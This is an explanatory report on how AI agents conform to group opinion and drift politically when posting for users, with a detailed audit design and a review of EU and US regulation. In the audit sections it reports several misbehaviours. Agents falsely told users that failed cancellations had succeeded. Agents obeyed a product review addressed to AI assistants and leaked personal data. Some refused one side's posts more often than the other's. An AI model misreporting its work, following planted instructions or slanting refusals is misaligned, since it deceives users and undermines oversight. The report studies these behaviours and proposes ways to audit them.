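A study in *npj Complexity* in November 2026 suggests that agents are more easily influenced than people. Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the work by Mingmin Feng, Eric Hitz and colleagues in Zurich and Budapest. In two earlier experiments, 277 people had judged energy policies and 284 had decided whether to switch to a new messaging app. The researchers gave similar tasks to five language models, including how many other people supported a policy or already used the app. Overall, the models needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the human participants did before they made the same choice.

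The researchers then simulated how a choice spreads through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. In 155,520 simulations, replacing people with agents made the choice spread further, and even a fairly small share of agents could have an effect.

An invented example shows how a few agents could have such a large effect. Ten people can all see each other's choices. One signs a petition unprompted, and the other nine will sign once 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people have signed, respectively. The petition stops at one signature, because nobody is willing to be second. If an agent acting for one of the people who would have waited for two signatures signs after seeing only one, everyone else follows and all ten sign, even though the other nine people still follow their original rules for when to sign.

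The study is limited because the models answered structured questions and never acted in a real network. The influence of other people's choices on picking a messaging app may also not carry over to views on abortion. Considering those choices is sensible with an app, since it is useless if none of your friends have it.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed any reason to prefer one option. Agents saw a list of everyone else's choices between two meaningless options and then chose for themselves. The probability that an agent picked a given option roughly followed

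P = ½ [1 + tanh(βd)]

where d is that option's lead (0.2 for a 60–40 split) and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 1, an agent facing that split picks the majority's option about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split. At β = 2, it does so 69% of the time, and the majority grows. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The tendency usually weakened in larger groups. These models are old, and an agent with no profile and no reason to prefer either option has little to go on except the majority.

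When questions have a right answer, models seem harder to sway. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven other participants supposedly agreed on. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, and only 6.7% of the time when they reasoned first. In a classic human study that the researchers cite, the figure was 32%. The tasks differed, so the exact difference means little, but the result contradicts any general claim that models conform more than people do.

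Without reasoning, the models also followed a wrong majority more often when the prompt described its members as fellow AI assistants (17.4% of the time) than when it described them as human (11.8%). A personal agent might therefore go along with a wrong majority more often on a forum full of agents than among its user's neighbours. Reasoning removed most of this difference, which is another argument for letting an agent reason before it posts.

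Political questions resemble the energy and messaging tasks more than an exam, because often no answer is simply correct. But a personal agent also has a user's view to defend, which none of these experiments included. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it tested moved towards a group's answer mostly when they might have given that answer, or one close to it in meaning, anyway, and almost never when it was far from what they might have said. If that holds for opinions, an agent surrounded by opponents might soften its wording without changing sides.

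Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook kept writing much as before, whatever feedback their posts received and whoever they interacted with. The researchers suspect that the underlying model or the initial instructions determine what an agent writes about. If so, agents could give a forum a persistent slant without influencing each other.

Like-minded company may be the greater risk for agents that do respond. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Menczer, 2026) reports simulated conversations in which one model tried to make another, playing a human character, more extreme. The attempts worked better when they reinforced a belief the character already held than when they promoted one the character had considered unimportant, and the effect spread to related beliefs. Few forum threads contain someone trying to radicalise an agent, but an agent that mostly reads posts from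 its user's side would still receive plenty of reinforcement. It could become more extreme than a user who never reads those posts.

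## How to audit an agent for political drift

An audit could compare users' earlier views, their agents' posts and the users' own judgments of those posts. Field studies have not yet made this comparison, though most of its parts already exist in other studies.

### From the first interview to the user's verdict

The auditor starts with people who already use a personal agent. In a first interview, each person rates a set of propositions from −100 to +100 and says how much each issue matters to her. She should also be able to say she has no firm view, because agents seem to have particular trouble with such people. The auditor stores the answers where the agent can't read them. Otherwise they could end up in the profile, and the audit would test an unusually well-informed agent.

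Two weeks later, before the agent posts anything on these issues, the user rates the propositions again. This time she also lists her reasons and doubts, and writes a short paragraph as if she were posting it herself. Comparing the two ratings shows how much her answers vary without an agent. The second rating also helps the auditor avoid mistaking that variation for drift. Someone who usually answers +30 may answer +45 in the first interview, and an agent that posts at +30 would then seem to have moderated her view by 15 points. The auditor can avoid most of this error by using the first rating to sort users into supporters and opponents and the second to measure drift.

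The agent then runs for about a month with its usual model, profile and schedule. The auditor should download its posts and replies from the platform, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open models as agents that book and cancel services for a simulated user. When the platform obstructed cancellation, 440 attempts failed, and in 184 of those the agent told the user that it had cancelled.

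Next, the auditor mixes the users' own paragraphs with the agents' posts, and about ten people read each text without knowing who or what wrote it. Readers place the writer on the same scale from −100 to +100, rate the tone and tick the reasons they find. If a user gave four reasons, and her agent's post contains two of them and three new ones, the post covers half of her reasons, and 60% of its reasons are not hers. For replies, readers also need to see the message the agent was answering.

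In the last interview, the user rates the propositions once more, reads the posts and says whether she would have published them. Where the agent conceded a point, the auditor first shows her the opponent's message and asks how she would have answered it. She then rates the propositions a final time. An invented user might produce these results on rent caps:

| Measurement | Position |
|---|---|
| First interview | +35 |
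| Second interview, two weeks later | +25 |
| Readers' placement of her own paragraph | +20 |
| Readers' placement of her agent's posts | +48 |
| Last interview, before she reads the posts | +28 |
| Last interview, after she reads them | +40 |

The posts are 23 points from the view she gave just before the agent started. The paragraph she wrote herself is only 5 points away, so the agent misled readers far more than her own writing would have. After reading the posts, she moved 12 points towards them. An auditor who interviewed her only at the end would have found a gap of 8 points and thought the agent was fairly accurate.

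### How many users it takes

One user's results could be chance. Suppose that drift varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. With one post per user, the number of users needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Comparing two groups takes more people because both averages are uncertain. To detect a 3-point difference between the shifts of left-leaning and right-leaning users, the auditor needs about 392 people in each group.

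| Smallest effect to detect | Standard deviation | Users for one average | Users per group for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 15 | 196 | 392 |
| 5 points | 15 | 71 | 141 |
| 10 points | 15 | 18 | 35 |
| 3 points | 30 | 785 | 1,570 |

An audit needs fewer people to detect a 3-point exaggeration than to detect a 3-point difference between the two sides' shifts. Exaggeration is half that difference, so a 3-point difference is an exaggeration of only 1.5 points. For a 3-point exaggeration, 98 supporters and 98 opponents are enough, and the same 196 people are also enough to detect a 3-point pull.

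The assumed standard deviation of 15 may be too low. If individual readers' placements of a text have a standard deviation of 30, the average of ten readers has a standard error of about 9.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 13.4. That leaves little room within the assumed 15 for real differences between users. A small pilot study should replace the assumption with a measured value before anyone pays for the full audit.

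With 196 users, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so an average of zero would rule out all but a small overall drift. It could still hide drift on individual topics. Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts in favour of feminism and against atheism, and an average over both topics would partly hide these biases. An auditor can ask the same users about several topics, as long as the audit reports each one separately and allows for the number of tests, since about one in 20 topics with no drift will look significant by chance.

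Homogenisation needs a different test. The auditor could show readers one agent's post next to paragraphs by five users on the same side, and ask which user the agent speaks for. Readers who guess would be right 20% of the time. If readers do no better than that, the posts have lost whatever distinguished the users' own paragraphs.

### Several posts from one user

An active agent may write dozens of posts in a month, but they don't count as dozens of users. If the profile wrongly says that a user opposes rent caps, every post about them will repeat the mistake. With k posts per user and a correlation of r between the drift in any two posts by the same agent, the number of independent posts is effectively

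effective number = total posts / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For example, 40 users with five posts each provide 200 posts. If r is 0.4, these carry only as much information as 200 / 2.6 ≈ 77 independent posts, far short of 196. Treating all 200 as independent would make the results look much more precise than they are.

Extra posts still help a little. Under the same assumptions, 102 users with five posts each would be enough to detect a 3-point drift. But the auditor would need about 79 users no matter how many posts each agent wrote. Replies in a single thread cause a similar problem, even when they come from different agents, because they all respond to the same argument.

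### Finding the cause

Supporters and opponents of rent caps also differ in ways that could affect drift. One group may be older, for example, or may have told its agents more. Mirror-image profiles remove these differences. With a user's permission, the auditor copies her profile, replaces her stance and reasons with opposite ones, and leaves everything else alone. Both versions then answer the same threads in a test that publishes nothing, and the auditor calculates the pull and the exaggeration from their shifts. A person who holds the opposite view should write the reversed reasons, since a biased model might make a weaker case for one side. This test can't replace the interviews, because the mirror-image profile has no real user to judge its posts.

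Liu's benchmark applies the same idea to 192 booking situations, each with a control version and nine others that each change one thing. In one version, the agent's memory contains an outdated preference, which made little difference. In another, the memory records that the user is undecided and wants the agent to ask her, but the agents asked only 46% of the time. A third contains a product review addressed to AI assistants. When such a review included a request for personal details, the agents passed on at least one in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review.

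All three have political equivalents: an old opinion that the user has since dropped, an issue she hasn't made up her mind about, and a forum reply with hidden instructions for agents. But a political post, unlike a booking, has no correct answer that a program can check. Liu also counts unnecessary questions, because an agent could be perfectly faithful by asking its user about everything, which would defeat the purpose of having one. Among the models tested, the more faithful ones asked fewer unnecessary questions.

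The auditor should also swap the underlying model while keeping the profile, instructions and threads the same, and run each model several times. If the drift changes, the model is part of the cause. If it doesn't, the cause may be the profile, the instructions or a tendency the models share.

Removing instructions one at a time can narrow down the cause of drift. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this in their audit of X's "Explain this post" button, whose prompt gives Grok four guidelines. After testing the full prompt on 78 posts about abortion, they repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time.

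Besides the 24-point gap in how often Grok's claims supported pro-life and pro-choice posts, the researchers measured how often the claims contradicted a post. 10% of claims about pro-choice posts did so, compared with 4% of claims about pro-life posts, and the researchers' statistical model estimated the difference at 4 points. Adding the guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives" to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in contradictions by 5. No other guideline significantly widened both gaps. The guideline to provide only context and background led to more neutral claims, and the guideline to provide scientific studies led to fewer.

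The removal test is stronger evidence than the original gap because it compares results on the same 78 posts with and without a guideline. In the original gap, the pro-life and pro-choice posts may have differed in other ways, such as how clearly people wrote them. All 78 posts cover one topic, so results might differ on other subjects.

An auditor could delete "Have opinions" from a personal agent's persona file and run the same threads again. If two instructions each produce the slant on their own, removing only one changes nothing, so this method can miss a cause. Testing every combination of four instructions would catch such cases, but it takes 16 versions instead of the five needed to remove them one at a time.

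### What the agent doesn't post

An audit can miss drift if it scores only the posts an agent agrees to write. Suppose a model refuses to write 2% of the posts left-leaning users request and 12% of those right-leaning users request. If it refuses the bluntest ones, the remaining right-wing posts may match their users' views well, even though the agent has kept some of those users' strongest opinions out of the discussion. The auditor should therefore report refusal rates for each side alongside the drift scores.

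An audit should measure the agent's choice of topics separately. Suppose a user would devote 50% of her posts to schools, 30% to rents and 20% to immigration, while her agent's shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. Half the sum of the differences is (30 + 0 + 30) / 2 = 30, so 30% of the agent's posts would have to change subject to match her priorities. However, the agent can only answer threads that exist, and few may have been about schools. The auditor can allow for this by saving a list of every thread the agent read, showing the user a random sample without revealing which ones the agent joined, and asking which she would have joined.

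### Loyal agents and faithful ones

Some silences serve the user. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether agents reveal private information that the other side could exploit, for example in a rent negotiation, and whether manipulative information changes their decisions. To measure leakage, a second model plays the opponent. It sees only the conversation and tries to reconstruct the private facts. The score is

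leakage = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is how much harm fact i could do, from 1 to 3, and sᵢ is how fully the opponent recovered it, from 0 to 1. If the opponent fully recovers a fact with weight 3, recovers a third of one with weight 2 and misses one with weight 1, the leakage is (3 + 0.67) / 6, or about 61%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11%, GPT-5.5 scored 19%, and the small model Qwen3-4B scored 58%, which fell to 19% after the researchers trained it against such an opponent.

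An auditor could use the same method to check what strangers can infer about a user from her agent's posts. But loyalty in this sense can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose a user supports rent caps but would accept an exemption for new buildings. She may want her agent not to reveal this in a negotiation, but leaving it out of a public post makes her seem more extreme than she is. The agent can't satisfy both aims, and an auditor can't tell which one it failed without asking the user what she wanted it to say.

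### Models as readers

Human readers are expensive, so auditors will want model judges to do part of the work. If 102 users have five posts each and ten people read every post, the audit needs 5,100 readings, not counting replies.

Huang and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with those of four people on 120 cases and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.93, depending on the measure. A judge from another developer ranked the agents in the same order but gave them different absolute scores. This agreement is good enough to rank agents but not to audit one for a shift of 3 points, because a judge that places every post 10 points too far left could still correlate perfectly with human ratings. The transition matrix in *Stance Drift* has a similar weakness, since the same model wrote the arguments and read them.

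A sample of human ratings can correct such an error. Suppose the judge gives 2,000 posts an average drift of +8, and people rate a random 200 of them. On those 200, the judge's average is +9 and the people's is +4, so the judge is 5 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 8 − 5 = +3. The auditor should make this correction separately for supporters and opponents, because a judge that misrates only one side's posts will create a false pull. The margin of error must also include the uncertainty from basing the correction on only 200 posts.

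### When the user has changed her mind

The last interview may show that a user's views have moved towards those in her agent's posts. An auditor then has to decide whether the change is harmful or just the ordinary effect of reading a good argument. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, suggest comparing such changes with those in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions again. People who disagree about policy may still accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind.

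The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of participants discussed the policies, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. On average, the opinions of those who discussed the policies moved in broadly the same directions as in the polls, and the control group's did not. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, and the conversations didn't narrow it. The researchers suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but they haven't tested this.

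A drift audit could borrow the control group by having some users' agents do only non-political work for the month, which would show how much opinions change without political posts. The comparison with polls is harder to borrow because it applies to average shifts across many people, so it can't show whether one user had good reasons to change her mind. The polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. More than half of the proposals they used are about chatbots. An agent could also do well on this test by moving every user's posts towards the result of a deliberative poll, while misrepresenting nearly all of those users.

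### Privacy

The audit collects people's political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, and links them to their agents' profiles. Those profiles may also describe family members and colleagues who never agreed to take part. The auditor can reduce the risk by running the comparison on the user's own computer and collecting only the scores. Human readers still have to see some texts, and removing names won't hide the author of a post that anyone can find with a search engine. The texts they see should therefore carry no label linking a person's private interview answers to their public posts.

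The agent may reveal too much about the user during the audit. When Liu's booking forms included two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, agents sent unneeded personal details in 58% of attempts, up from 2.4%. An auditor's questionnaire could have the same effect, so the auditor should ask the user for her information rather than let the agent fill in the form.

### Who could run the audit

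| Auditor | Sees best | Can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Every version of the model and how it was trained | The model | Chooses its own test and rarely knows what users think |
| Platform | All posts and threads, including deleted ones | Its own prompts and tools | Usually can't see the profiles of outside agents |
| Outside researchers | Whatever volunteers and companies share | Test profiles, and the model in a test agent | Volunteers may be unusual, and companies can end access |
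| User | Her own opinions, profile and posts | Her profile and choice of model | Has few posts and may come to agree with them |

Only developers can fix the model itself, but their tests are most credible when outsiders can repeat them, as they can with Anthropic's even-handedness test. Platforms can easily ask users for their verdicts, as Habermolt does in its weekly review email, but most users may ignore the request.

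A user can run a small check herself. She writes down her position, has her agent draft ten posts, and asks a few friends to place the posts on the scale without telling them why. If the posts vary as much as those in the earlier example, ten will reliably reveal only a drift of about 12 points or more. The check is too crude to detect a typical exaggeration, but it would reveal a reversed opinion.

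Outside researchers seem best placed to run the full audit, since they can recruit users, hire readers and publish a result that embarrasses a company. They would still need the developer to keep the model version fixed for a month and the platform to supply the threads the agent read.

### Who could require one in Europe

No EU rule clearly obliges anyone to test an agent for political drift. Tsirtsis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about biased editing tools after examining the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. They wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The European Union also amended it in July 2026, but neither the correction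 nor the amendment closes the gap they found.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether the tests must cover political slant. Developers of the largest models must also assess "systemic risks", but the researchers doubt that slanted editing would qualify. Stricter duties, including tests for bias, apply to systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. A personal agent normally has another purpose, and the amendments have postponed those duties until 2 December 2027.

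The EU's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission has published guidelines on them and a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. Developers must mark the text their systems generate. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks could help auditors find posts by agents, but they can't show whether a post matches its user's views.

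Organisations must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private user whose agent argues about rents would probably not have to disclose anything.

The amendments did strengthen the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. It can inspect companies' premises, appoint independent auditors and order companies to give it access to their AI systems. These powers cover systems whose model and software come from the same company, and AI built into very large platforms. An OpenClaw agent running on Claude combines products from two suppliers, so it would normally fall to national authorities. Both the Office and the national authorities are there to enforce the Act's duties, so if none of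 those duties covers drift, they have little basis for demanding an audit of it.

The Digital Services Act may be more useful. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to civic discourse and elections, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The amended AI Act makes these duties the starting point for AI built into such platforms, which would include X's button. Moltbook and Habermolt are far too small to meet the threshold.

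Whether slanted text counts as a risk to civic discourse is unsettled. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a court would want evidence that such text affects opinions or votes, and researchers may need the platforms' data to produce that evidence. They cite a report that all the platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support an independent body for researchers' access to data.

### Who could require one in the United States

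The American rules on political neutrality cover models that federal agencies buy. Vought's memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), explains how agencies must apply President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". Models must be truthful and nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Agencies must obtain basic documents about each model and a way for staff to report violations. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired political requests. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) passed the requirements on to its purchasing staff in May.

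These rules give private users no right to an audit. The exception for prompted judgments suits personal agents, which have to be able to write partisan posts for partisan users. But the ban covers only intentional partisan judgments, so a slant that training produced by accident could fall outside it.

The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, has proposed going further. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* describes a draft from March 2026 that would have subjected contractors to unannounced government assessments for bias. As of August, a revised draft still let the government test models with its own benchmarks, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). EPIC and three other organisations objected that nobody had defined "ideological neutrality", so officials could use the tests to push models towards an administration's politics.

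That is a serious objection to any compulsory test in which the government decides what counts as neutral. A drift audit is less open to it because it compares the agent's positions with each user's own recorded opinions. A city council that accepts comments from agents wouldn't have to wait for a national law. It could require an independent audit of any agent that takes part and publish the results for each model before the consultation opens.
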